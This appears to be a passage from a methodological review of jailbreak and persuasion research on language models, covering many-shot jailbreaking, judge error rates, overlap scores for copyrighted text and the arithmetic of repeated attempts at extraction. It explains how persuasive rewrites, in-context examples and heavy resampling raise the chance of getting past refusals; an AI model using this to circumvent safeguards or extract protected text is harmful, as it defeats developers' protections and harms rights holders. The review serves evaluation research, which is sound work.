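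Persuasion thus appears to be far more effective per attempt than a change of style. However, the style mutations are weak controls, because a misspelling or a question mark alters a request much less than a persuasive rewrite does. Both sets of rates also come from an automatic judge, and *SORRY-Bench* warns that a reply to a persuasive request may contain a bulleted list that looks like help but doesn't answer the request.

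Small changes in vocabulary alone can substantially change how often models refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes an experiment on harmless requests that models wrongly refused. Researchers replaced one alarming word in each request with a synonym not associated with harm, and refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so asking again with slightly different text does not explain the fall. A persuasive rewrite may also replace several alarming words, and a researcher who compares it only with the original will attribute the whole effect to persuasion.

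A neutral paraphrase makes it possible to separate the two:

persuasive − original = (paraphrase − original) + (persuasive − paraphrase)

Each term is a compliance rate. If a model complies with 20% of original requests, 32% of neutral paraphrases and 45% of persuasive versions, rewording accounts for 12 points of the 25-point rise and persuasion for the other 13. The comparison is fair only if the paraphrases come from the same rewriting model as the persuasive versions, are about as long, pass the same intent check and get the same number of attempts.

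*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) compares urgent and neutral Korean requests to AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools. The experiment covered 52 harmful tasks in simulated environments. The largest of three Qwen3 models broke a safety rule in 15.4% of runs when the request was urgent and 5.1% when it was neutral. The two smaller models showed the same pattern at lower rates.

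But the urgent requests also told the agent to skip procedural checks, so Kim removed that instruction and added neutral openings of similar length to the control requests. Urgent requests then led to at least one violation on nine tasks for the largest model, compared with eight for the control requests. For the other two models, the counts were four versus two and four versus one. Urgency still led to violations on more tasks for all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few violations, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

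On the largest model, polite and indirect requests led to fewer violations than neutral ones, so a single neutral version is an unreliable baseline. Several paraphrases would be better.

Researchers who study peer pressure on language models face the same problem. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) measures a "speaker-free floor", which is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the pressure has no apparent human source. In a control for the length of the added text, models still changed 19.7% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. An experiment without such controls would count those changes as deference to other people.

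The main studies of automatic persuasion do not compare persuasive variants with neutral paraphrases. Long and colleagues compare the variants with the original requests instead, while Moshood and colleagues have paraphrases and careful human checks but no persuasive variants. Jordan notes that a paraphrase control is also missing from the experiment in which asking for an explanation instead of usable content removed almost every refusal. That control would reword each request as thoroughly but still ask for the usable content.

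Random changes to a request add no argument and rarely alter the task, so they show how much an attacker can gain just by retrying with slightly different input. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success on open-weight models of intermediate size rises with the number of attempts but does not follow one fixed power law.

### Examples for the rewriting model

Researchers often add *few-shot examples*, worked examples placed in a prompt for a model to imitate. Their effect depends on which model receives them. If E is the set of examples, Qθm(q | t, E) describes a rewriting model given the examples, while Pθ(E, qm) describes a target model given them. In the first case, the target model receives only the finished request.

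*SORRY-Bench* gave GPT-4 examples to help it write mutated requests. Zeng and colleagues had gone further by retraining their rewriting model on persuasive prompts that had worked. Long and colleagues used five examples for each technique and appear to have given them to the rewriting model, since their experiments compare ways of producing persuasive requests. Their description is ambiguous, however, because it sometimes mentions nudging a model's responses.

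Examples can improve a rewriting model's output by leading it to write better arguments or by showing it that a request to quote should remain a request to quote. The second effect would reduce drift and raise overlap scores even if the arguments were no better. Long and colleagues helped to separate these effects by testing rewriting with and without examples, each with and without the intent check. The most informative comparison is among variants that passed the check, where overlap was higher for those written with examples. However, an imperfect check could still let more drifted variants through in one set than in the other.

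### Examples in the target model's context

Examples have a more direct effect when they are in the target model's prompt. Language models can pick up a task from their input without any change to their weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. For example, many models will translate an English word into French after a few English words paired with their French translations. The same ability can work against refusal training if a prompt contains examples of an assistant granting requests it should refuse.

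Anil and colleagues described this attack in 2024 under the name many-shot jailbreaking. As Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, recount, it worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, and its strength grew predictably with the number of examples. The measure was the negative log-likelihood of an unwanted answer, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that answer. If L is this number and n is the number of examples, the relationship is approximately a power law:

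L(n) = C × n^(−α)

C sets the starting level and α sets how quickly resistance declines. Doubling n always reduces L by the same proportion, whether from 10 to 20 examples or from 100 to 200. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is a straight line with slope −α.

Ackerman and Panickssery found the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. A handful of examples generally had little effect, while several dozen made the model highly likely to give inappropriate answers. The researchers measured the likelihood of one chosen answer, which is only a proxy for compliance, so they also had two other models judge what Llama wrote.

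Earlier work had suggested that further training could raise C but not reduce α, which would let an attacker always overcome the training by adding examples. But when Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model on conversations in which it recovered after a run of bad examples, the slope became much flatter and in some tests disappeared. The model's input limit of 8,192 tokens restricted how many examples they could test, so the result may not hold for models that accept much longer prompts.

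The effect of adding examples depends on more than their number. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed harmful examples with harmless ones, in which an assistant helpfully answers an ordinary question. If models learned only that "the assistant complies", both kinds would have the same effect. The researchers tested four open-weight models on 1,404 harmful requests, varying the total from 4 to 128 examples and the harmful share from none to all.

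Compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, but stayed low on GPT-OSS-20B at every number of examples tested. In-context learning therefore doesn't inevitably make a model susceptible to long runs of examples, although the experiment doesn't show what protected GPT-OSS-20B.

To measure the effect of the harmless examples, Dai and Patel fitted this equation, in which Nh and Nb are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples:

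log-odds of compliance = β0 + β1 log(Nh + 1) + β2 log(Nb + 1)

| Model | β2 | Effect of harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | Lower compliance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | Lower compliance |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 | No significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slightly higher compliance |

With natural logarithms, the equation implies that adding 31 harmless examples would roughly halve Gemma's odds of compliance (a factor of 32^(−0.201)). Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges prompt the model to act in its usual role. Jordan similarly found that a harmless opening question lowered compliance, though those requests were for opinions.

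Training affects how a model responds to the mixture. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo saved at different stages of training. Harmless examples increased compliance with harmful requests in the version trained only to imitate good answers. This effect disappeared after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

Order matters too, because the most recent examples had the strongest influence. The main experiments put the harmful examples last, immediately before the test request, which probably made them look more powerful than they would in a random order. Dai and Patel also counted a reply as compliance whenever an automatic classifier did not label it a refusal, so an evasive or useless reply could count as a success. The test requests never changed, so drift could not distort the results.

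A prompt can contain harmful material without presenting it as a pattern to follow. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests the effects of the content and the cue to continue separately, as part of a study of whether harmful examples make a model misbehave more widely. The researchers put harmful documents, or safe documents of matched length, into a prompt and either presented them neutrally or asked the model to continue in the same way. The effect depended on the cue as well as the content. The scripted answer in the Wharton study's commitment prompt does not separate these two influences.

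## Scoring outputs and counting repeated attempts

To report how often persuasion works, researchers must first decide which replies count as successes. For restricted text, they rely on a *judge*, usually a program, to decide whether the model complied. For copyrighted text, they can measure how much of the original wording the output contains. With either method, the same replies can appear to be a serious leak or no leak at all, depending on the measure chosen. The result also depends on the number of attempts.

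### Counting compliance

A compliance rate is the number of replies that count as compliance divided by the number of attempts. The simplest way to score replies is to search them for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counted a reply as a success if it contained none of 30 such phrases, had at least ten characters and was not an error or a block message. A remark that chemistry has a long history would pass this test, as would a recipe that doesn't work. A full answer would fail if it ended with a warning that contained one of the phrases.

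*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword judge and a GPT-4 judge with human labels. The keyword judge wrongly counted 53.2% of the failed attempts as successes, while GPT-4 wrongly counted 4.8%. Each missed 13.2% of the real successes.

Errors of this kind change the size of an effect as well as its starting level. If c is the true compliance rate, f is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes, and m is the share of successes it misses, then

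reported rate = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f

Suppose persuasion raises true compliance from 10% to 30%. With the error rates above, the keyword judge would report a rise from 57% to 63%, and GPT-4 a rise from 13% to 29%. Both would understate the real increase of 20 points. This assumes that each judge has the same error rates with and without persuasion. If persuasive requests lead to long, vague replies that are wrongly scored as compliance more often than plain refusals are, the reported rate can rise even when true compliance has not changed.

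Graded scales keep more information, but researchers often convert the grades to a yes or no. *Snare* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 and counts only a 5 as a success, as Zeng and colleagues did. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also uses five levels but counts any score of 3 or higher, and its level 3 includes incomplete instructions with heavy caveats. If ten replies receive four 1s, three 3s, two 4s and one 5, the first rule gives a success rate of 10% and the second gives 60%.

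*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges against human labels. One of the two test sets contained 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none an outright refusal. Human labelers marked 73 of these (22%) as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that counted every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak would have been wrong about the other 78%.

The two judges that agreed best with the human labels split the decision into parts. StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the rest of the reply is. JADES breaks the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. On the 330 replies, JADES wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures as successes. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single verdict, was right about only 64.7% of the replies it labelled successes. The other test set comes from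 the JADES paper and could have favoured its judge, but JADES came first on both sets.

### Vague answers, wrong answers and judges that disagree

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examines 6,642 replies that a version of StrongREJECT had classified as harmful. Human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper gives these counts but swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement.) Many of the other replies were outright refusals, or seemed to engage with the request but changed the subject or left out what mattered. The judge is probably more accurate than this in ordinary use, because some of the attacks generated thousands of replies per request, which gave it many chances to make a mistake.

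The human labellers did not check whether the answers were correct. Their task was to judge whether the model tried to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. StrongREJECT's rating of how convincing a reply is doesn't solve this problem, because a fluent wrong answer can be convincing. Checking whether the instructions a model gives would work requires an expert or, for some requests, a dangerous experiment.

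Judges can also miss compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that they often labeled compliant answers as "evasion". One judge could agree with a much stronger one on nearly 80% of replies and still undercount successful jailbreaks by a factor of more than 20. High agreement is easy to reach when most replies are refusals, so the paper recommends publishing how many replies the judge put in each category. If almost none are in the compliance category, either the target model is very safe or the judge is not working.

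Larger judge models also disagree. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five recent models from different companies rated the same 6,840 attempts. Four rated between 58.3% and 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. The study confirmed a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judges agreed. This removes many borderline cases, but four judges can still make the same mistake.

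The differences can be even larger when success is rare. *Escaping Alignment* had two judges score the same 12 million replies from a small open-weight model. The success rate per reply was 4.4% under one judge, 0.3% under the other, and 0.12% if both had to agree.

### Three overlap scores on one sentence

For protected text, many researchers use ROUGE, a family of scores that originally served to grade automatic summaries. The two that matter most here measure *precision*, the share of the output that matches the reference text:

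ROUGE-1 precision = words in the output that also occur in the reference ÷ words in the output

ROUGE-L precision = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ words in the output

ROUGE-1 counts matching words regardless of order, and a word can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. A *common subsequence* is a series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, possibly with other words in between. The *longest common substring* is the longest unbroken run of words that the two texts share.

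Take this invented sentence of 12 words as the reference: "The keeper lit the lamp and waited for the boats to return."

| Output | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-L precision | Longest common substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the boats the keeper lit a lamp and waited | 9/10 = 0.9 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 3 words |
| The dog and the cat ran to the back door | 5/10 = 0.5 | 4/10 = 0.4 | 1 word |
| The keeper lit the lamp and | 6/6 = 1.0 | 6/6 = 1.0 | 6 words |

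In the first output, every word except "a" occurs in the reference. The longest common subsequence is "the keeper lit lamp and waited", but no unbroken run is longer than three words. The second output is unrelated to the reference and scores above zero only because both contain "the", "and" and "to". A refusal usually scores above zero for the same reason. The third output reproduces only half of the reference sentence but has a precision of 1. Dividing by the length of the reference instead gives *recall*, which is 6/12, or 0.5, for this output.

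Precision can also be low when a model copies the entire reference. Suppose a model reproduces a 100-word reference passage exactly, then adds 300 words of comment. Both precision scores are 100/400, or 0.25, which is lower than the score for the dog and the cat, but recall is 1.0 and the longest common substring is 100 words. The average overlap score for a set of long replies may therefore be a poor measure of how much protected text they contain.

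The longest common substring has the opposite weakness. If a model copies a 101-word passage but changes the middle word, the longest match is only 50 words. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, accept a mismatched word if the two words before it match, so their method can recognise a passage that differs from the reference only in a few British or American spellings.

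### Scores for whole books

A book-length output is rarely a perfect copy. Ahmed and colleagues designed *near-verbatim recall* to tolerate small errors without counting chance matches. The calculation has five steps before the final division:

1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then repeat the search in the text before and after it. This produces a set of matching blocks in the same order in both texts.
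2. Merge neighbouring blocks if at most two words separate them in either text and the two gaps are nearly equal.
3. Discard blocks with fewer than 20 matched words.
4. Merge the remaining blocks again, this time across gaps of up to ten words.
5. Discard blocks with fewer than 100 matched words.

near-verbatim recall = matched words in the remaining blocks ÷ words in the book

Words in the gaps between matching runs don't count toward the score. Suppose a model reproduces two runs from a 10,000-word story, one of 60 words and one of 50. If four words separate them, they merge into a block of 110 matched words, and the score is 1.1%. If 30 words separate them, the method discards both and the score is zero. Ahmed and colleagues chose strict settings because they would rather miss some real extraction than count coincidences. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text, since 1.3% of *A Game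 of Thrones* is about 3,700 words.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, use a more inclusive measure called *book memorisation coverage*, or bmc@k. They collect many outputs and mark every word of the book that falls within a matching run of at least k words. They then unmark phrases that also appeared in the prompt, drop any remaining run shorter than k, and divide:

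bmc@k = words of the book marked at least once ÷ words in the book

If one output matches words 1 to 40 of a 1,000-word story and another matches words 31 to 70, coverage is 7%, because the shared words count once. Liu and colleagues set k at five and drew 100 outputs for each excerpt of a few hundred words. Runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the coverage in one of their two main experiments and 90% in the other. A high bmc@5 score may therefore combine fragments from thousands of replies, and it does not mean that any user received long passages.

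| Measure | What can raise it without copying | Copying it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 precision | Common words | An exact passage within a long reply |
| ROUGE-L precision | Common words in a usual order | An exact passage within a long reply; passages in a new order |
| Longest common substring | Stock phrases and titles | Every match except the longest; copies with scattered changes |
| Near-verbatim recall | Very little | Passages under 100 words; passages out of order |
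| bmc@k | Stock phrases, if k is small and there are many outputs | Copies with a change every few words; phrases also in the prompt |

None of these measures reliably detects a close retelling that borrows a book's plot and characters in new words.

### Long matches and the chance level

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gave every correct token a 50% chance, it would produce a particular run of ten tokens about once in 1,000 attempts, but a run of 50 only about once in 10^15. An exact 50-token match is therefore strong evidence that the model gave those words unusually high probabilities, which normally happens only if it has memorised them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Copyright Detective*, treat an unbroken match of more than 50 tokens as a strong sign of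 memorisation.

But some text is easy to predict, so researchers also need to know how often a model produces comparable text it was not trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this for OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the data ended. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and tested whether it continued the passage exactly.

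For continuations of ten tokens, extraction succeeded with 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer passages, which served as the chance level. About 24% of the apparent extractions could therefore be due to predictable text. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, and the researchers found that this passage had been in the training data after all.

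The same comparison can test one passage. The researcher calculates the probability that the model continues the passage exactly, does the same for N control passages, and computes

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the passage, the result is 0.001. This is meaningful only if the controls match the passage in source, format and length, and the researcher prompts the model the same way for all of them.

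Good controls are hard to find for a famous book. Cooper and colleagues used later books by the same novelists as controls, such as *Sunrise on the Reaping* for *The Hunger Games*. The newer novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen, so they removed those quotations before setting the chance level.

Controls also identify prompts that supply the target text themselves, for example by already containing it. Cooper and colleagues found the same problem with a more sophisticated method, which searches for a short prompt that produces a target sentence. The method succeeded with a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a sentence that a basketball player said long after the model's training had ended. A persuasive prompt that includes part of the target text needs the same control, using text that appeared after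 training ended.

Outsiders usually don't have a deployed model's probabilities or training data, but they can test the procedure on a novel published after training, as Ahmed and colleagues did, to see whether it produces matches when the model can't have memorised the text. For bmc@5, Liu and colleagues got an average score of 0.90 out of 100 when they compared pairs of unrelated books, and 11.10 when they compared a book with a large set of model outputs about a different book. An unmodified GPT-4o averaged 7.36 on the books themselves, so that score is not evidence that it reproduced 7% of them from memory.

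Mueller and colleagues use public-domain books as a different kind of control. If a model recites these but not copyrighted books, the likely reason is its safeguards rather than a general inability to recite. The comparison is imperfect, since old classics probably appear on more websites and models may have memorised them better.

Some researchers argue that extraction is weak evidence of memorisation because models can also complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data may have contained near-copies of such text, and that measuring how often matches occur by chance, using proper controls, answers the objection even if it did not. Their results support the objection for ten-token matches but not for 50-token matches.

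### Why no score settles infringement

Even a perfect match does not show that anyone broke the law, because the text may be out of copyright, the developer may have a licence, or an exception may allow the use. However, Mueller and colleagues explain that European law has no minimum length below which copying is always permitted. A short extract is protected if it is original enough, and a slightly altered copy can still infringe.

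Mueller and colleagues borrowed a threshold of 160 characters from a German law on platforms that host users' uploads. Under certain conditions, that law presumes that shorter extracts are legal. It wasn't written for language models, and a longer extract is not automatically illegal. Mueller and colleagues reject a 50-word limit that earlier researchers had taken from common practice, because it has no basis in European law. Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as technical proxies for the same reason.

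### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A language model can refuse a request many times and then grant it. Let p be the probability of success on one attempt, and let k now stand for the number of attempts. The probability that one attempt fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. Therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

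Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts before Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel. One success in 258 attempts suggests a success rate of about 0.4%, but this single result is compatible with rates from about 0.01% to 1.4%. The table below assumes a rate of exactly 0.4%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|
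| 1 | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| 20 | 8% | 0.08 |
| 258 | 64% | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 4 |

A researcher who stopped after 20 attempts would miss this leak 92% of the time. More generally, 20 failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, since they would happen about 5% of the time even if each attempt had a 14% chance of succeeding.

The formula also gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success, t:

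k ≥ log(1 − t) ÷ log(1 − p)

A prompt that succeeds on 0.4% of attempts must be tried 748 times for a 95% chance of at least one success. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) defines extraction in these terms, so a passage counts as extractable only for a stated number of attempts and a stated chance of success. Some memorised text would take an impractical number of attempts to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least likely passages would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts.

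When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, doubling it raises the chance of at least one success about as much as doubling the number of attempts, k. A persuasive prompt that raises p from 0.4% to 0.8% therefore about halves the number of attempts an attacker needs, but an attacker willing to make twice as many attempts could do without it.

If each of k attempts succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is k × p, which grows with the number of attempts even if the success rate stays the same. Suppose a researcher draws 60 answers to one plain request and 60 answers to each of 20 persuasive versions, and each answer has a 0.4% chance of containing a long copied passage in both conditions. The expected number of such answers is 0.24 for the plain request and 4.8 for the persuasive versions. On a chart that shows every answer as a dot, persuasion would appear to elicit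 more copying, though it had no effect. Comparing rates or drawing the same number of answers in each condition avoids this mistake.

A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never complies, and a judge wrongly counts 4.8% of its replies as successes. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will report at least one success in 20 attempts 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that methods that resample heavily benefit most from such errors. It recommends collecting several apparent successes for each request, and multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. With a precision of 25%, a reported rate of 80% would become 20%.

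### When the success rate differs between prompts

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some prompts are much more likely to work than others. The next table compares two invented sets of ten prompts, in which each prompt asks for something different. Both sets have an average success rate of 0.4% per attempt.

| Attempts per prompt | Prompts that succeed at least once, if all have a 0.4% rate | Prompts that succeed at least once, if one has a 4% rate and nine have 0% |
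|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| 258 | 64% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 10% |

The two sets look identical after one attempt, but after 258 the first model seems far less safe than the second, which will never grant nine of the ten requests. Putting an average rate into the formula overestimates the share of prompts that eventually succeed, unless all the prompts have the same rate.

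Real models fall between these extremes. *Escaping Alignment* sampled 30,000 replies from Qwen2.5-3B to each of 400 requests. Both judges rated only 0.12% of the replies as harmful, yet 377 of the requests produced at least one such reply. If every request had shared the average rate, each would have produced about 36 harmful replies, and there would have been almost no chance of any request producing none. The 23 requests that produced none must therefore have been much harder than average.

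The calculation changes if the ten prompts are different wordings of the same request, because an attacker needs only one of them to work and can divide the attempts among them. With 26 attempts at each wording, the chance of at least one success is about 65% in both invented sets. Repeating a single wording 260 times would give the same chance in the first set, but in the second it would fail unless the attacker chose the one wording that works.

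Attempts may also not be independent. If the user sets the model to always choose the most likely word, it may give nearly the same answer each time, so further attempts add little. Within one conversation, an early refusal can make later refusals more or less likely, as Jordan found. A provider may also block the account long before the thousandth attempt.

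## Persuasion tested on the openings of three novels

Long and colleagues tested persuasion by asking language models for the first 100 words of published novels, so they could measure how closely each answer matched the book. In most persuasion experiments, researchers ask for instructions or opinions and have no original text to compare with the answers. Persuasive requests sometimes drew answers very close to the original wording from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, two small models from 2024. Typical answers were much less close, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from persuasion.

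### The design

The three novels were *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *The Hobbit* and *A Game of Thrones*. Long and colleagues distinguish four ways to ask for existing text: extracting, repeating, paraphrasing and translating it. They studied only extraction and wrote six direct requests for each book.

A model then rewrote the requests using 14 persuasion techniques. Some appeal to credibility or to a relationship, others to logic or emotion, and one is foot-in-the-door. The researchers left social norms and urgency for later work, so the study has no equivalent of social proof or scarcity, both of which raised compliance in the Wharton experiment.

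The researchers produced rewrites with and without an intent check, and with and without five worked examples. They sampled 60 answers per request and scored each by ROUGE precision, the share of the answer's words that match the book in any order (ROUGE-1) or in the same order (ROUGE-L). To test whether the results held for other models, they repeated part of the experiment on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, using only *The Hobbit* and appeals to credibility.

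### Rewriting, checking and examples

On GPT-4o mini, persuasive rewriting alone did not generally raise scores above those of the direct requests. With the intent check, most of the persuasive requests scored higher than the direct ones, and adding the examples raised scores further. Long and colleagues present their scores only as charts, so the values here are approximate. For logical appeals, the highest median for any book was about 0.4 with both the check and the examples, and about 0.3 with only one of them or neither. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o mini, but the kinds of rewrite ranked in the same order. The trends on Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

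Rewriting may have done so little by itself partly because the instructions led the rewriting model to change what was being requested. *Copyright Detective*, a later study that reuses the persuasion strategies, reproduces the template for appeals to credibility. The template tells the model to keep the original intention, but its example turns a request for a step-by-step guide to setting up a Ponzi scheme into a milder one, in which a financial adviser asks how such schemes are structured. A model that imitates this example might turn a request for a novel's exact opening into a request for a description of it.

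The next table gives the height of the tallest bar in each technique's chart for GPT-4o mini. Each chart shows the average for the direct requests and the median for each set of rewrites, so in the lower rows the tallest bar could be the one for direct requests.

| Technique | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Appeal to credibility | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Logical appeal, emotional appeal, positive motivation, storytelling | 0.4 | 0.25 |
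| The other eight techniques | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.25 |

Most of these scores are too low to suggest that the typical answer copied the book. Common words alone can produce a ROUGE-1 score of 0.3, and a summary can score higher by repeating the characters' names. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 might mean only that the model has stopped refusing and started to discuss the novel.

On Claude 3 Haiku, the tallest bar for any of the 14 techniques was about 0.3 on ROUGE-1 and 0.15 on ROUGE-L. The ROUGE-L figure is not far above what a refusal can score. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asked the same model directly for the openings of 50 copyrighted bestsellers. The model refused every time, and its refusals averaged 0.079 on ROUGE-L, with a maximum of 0.116. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable because the reference texts differed in length, but they suggest that Claude 3 Haiku's typical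 answer to a persuasive request contained little or none of the book.

### Foot-in-the-door and *The Hobbit*

The highest median score came from foot-in-the-door requests for the opening of *The Hobbit*, where GPT-4o mini reached about 0.6 on ROUGE-1. Half or more of the words in such an answer could match the book in the same order. Common words alone are unlikely to explain such a high ROUGE-L score.

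The score still does not measure how much text the model copied, because a short quotation in a short answer also has high precision. A foot-in-the-door request starts small, for example by asking for a single line. If the model supplied a ten-word line and briefly declined the rest, the answer could score well while containing only a tenth of the requested passage. Long and colleagues illustrate the technique with a reply that avoids copying the book. Their paper does not report the length of the longest unbroken match, which would show whether the high-scoring answers contained one sentence or the whole passage.

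Long and colleagues also put the small request and the large one into a single rewritten message, whereas in the Wharton study the model's earlier answer was part of the conversation. Single-message appeals to commitment were among the weaker appeals in Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam's tests. The effect on *The Hobbit* may therefore depend on that book or on how the rewriting model phrased the requests.

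The foot-in-the-door effect was also the most striking among 84 combinations of technique, book and model, and the researchers report no confidence intervals or significance tests. With so many comparisons, the largest effect is likely to be partly due to chance. Repeating the test with a second set of foot-in-the-door rewrites would show how much of the effect remains.

### Stable medians and rising outliers

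Long and colleagues repeated the persuasive requests for 5, 10, 15 and 20 rounds. They first conclude that multiple rounds "do not significantly increase" the risk, because the medians hardly changed. But later they conclude that repetition substantially raises the risk, because answers with unusually high overlap became more common.

Both observations can be true, because the median doesn't measure the upper end of the distribution. Suppose each round produces 60 answers and 1% of them copy the passage. Five rounds would produce about three copies among 300 answers, and 20 rounds would produce about 12 among 1,200. In both cases, the median would be the score of an ordinary refusal or summary. Someone who wants the passage needs only one copy, so the number of copies matters more to them than the median.

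The paper also reports that the *share* of high-overlap answers grew. More attempts at the same request should not raise the share, which stays at 1% in the example. A real increase would mean that later answers differed from earlier ones, but the paper gives no counts to show this. The number of answers each round added is also unclear, because the chart captions give 60 per request for every condition.

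An outlier in these charts is not necessarily a copy. The researchers used box plots, in which the box spans the middle half of the scores and an outlier is any score more than one and a half box lengths beyond the box. If the middle half fell between 0.18 and 0.22, an answer that scored 0.30 would be an outlier, even if it shared only common words with the book.

The highest individual scores are more informative. The charts cover four techniques: positive motivation and appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. The table shows the highest ROUGE-L score for each.

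| Novel | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hobbit* | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.25 to 0.8 | 0.35 to 0.8 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.2 |

With every technique, each model gave at least one answer that closely matched part of *The Hobbit*. For the *Harry Potter* novel, only the emotional appeal produced a close match from GPT-4o mini, while positive motivation produced the highest score on Claude 3 Haiku. Each of these results can depend on a single answer, so they are a poor guide to which technique works best.

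No answer came close to the opening of *A Game of Thrones*. The models may have refused, or they may have complied but been unable to reproduce the wording, as happened when Ahmed and colleagues got GPT-4.1 to write at length about the same novel. The researchers could have checked by counting how many of the low-scoring answers were refusals and how many were invented prose.

The study also did not repeat the direct requests for 20 rounds, so its charts can't show whether persuasion produced the high-scoring answers or whether enough direct requests would have done the same.

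*SHIELD* reports a similar pattern with 76 older jailbreak templates, most of which did not work. When the researchers added these templates to their direct requests, Claude 3 Haiku's average ROUGE-L score fell from 0.079 to 0.053, but its highest score rose from 0.116 to 0.557. Part of the rise may be due to the larger number of attempts, since trying every template on all 50 books would take 3,800, compared with 50 for the direct requests.

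### A mean compared with a median

The main charts in Long and colleagues' paper compare the average score for direct requests with the median score for persuasive ones, which can create a difference where none exists. For example, if more than half of a set of 60 answers are copied passages that score 0.9 and the rest are refusals that score 0.2, the median is 0.9 but the average is lower.

| Answers that copy the passage | Mean | Median |
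|---|---|---|
| 12 of 60 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| 36 of 60 | 0.62 | 0.9 |

When copying is rare, the mean is higher than the median, so the comparison favours the direct requests. This was probably the usual situation in the experiment, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain most of the advantage the researchers found for persuasion, and it may even have hidden an effect of rewriting by itself. When more than half of the answers copy the passage, the median is higher and the comparison favours persuasion, as may have happened with foot-in-the-door and *The Hobbit*.

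Using medians for both would remove the mismatch but still not reflect rare copies. A more useful comparison would give the share of answers with a long unbroken match, using the same number of answers to direct and persuasive requests.

Even a fair comparison of this kind would measure the effects of persuasion and rewording together, because the study has no neutral paraphrases. The published example of an appeal to credibility adds an academic purpose, much more formal language and a request that the model respect copyright rules. Any of these changes could affect the answer.

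### Famous books and old models

All three books are famous fantasy novels, which OpenAI's models are especially likely to have memorised. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) tested which books these models had memorised and found that science fiction and fantasy novels, bestsellers and popular public-domain works were among those memorised most strongly.

The *Harry Potter* novel is an extreme case. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), researchers reproduced the whole book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only a short snippet from its opening. Models may also recall a novel's first page more easily than a page from the middle, because reviews and retailers' previews often reproduce it. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much of an ordinary book, or even of the rest of these books, persuasion could extract.

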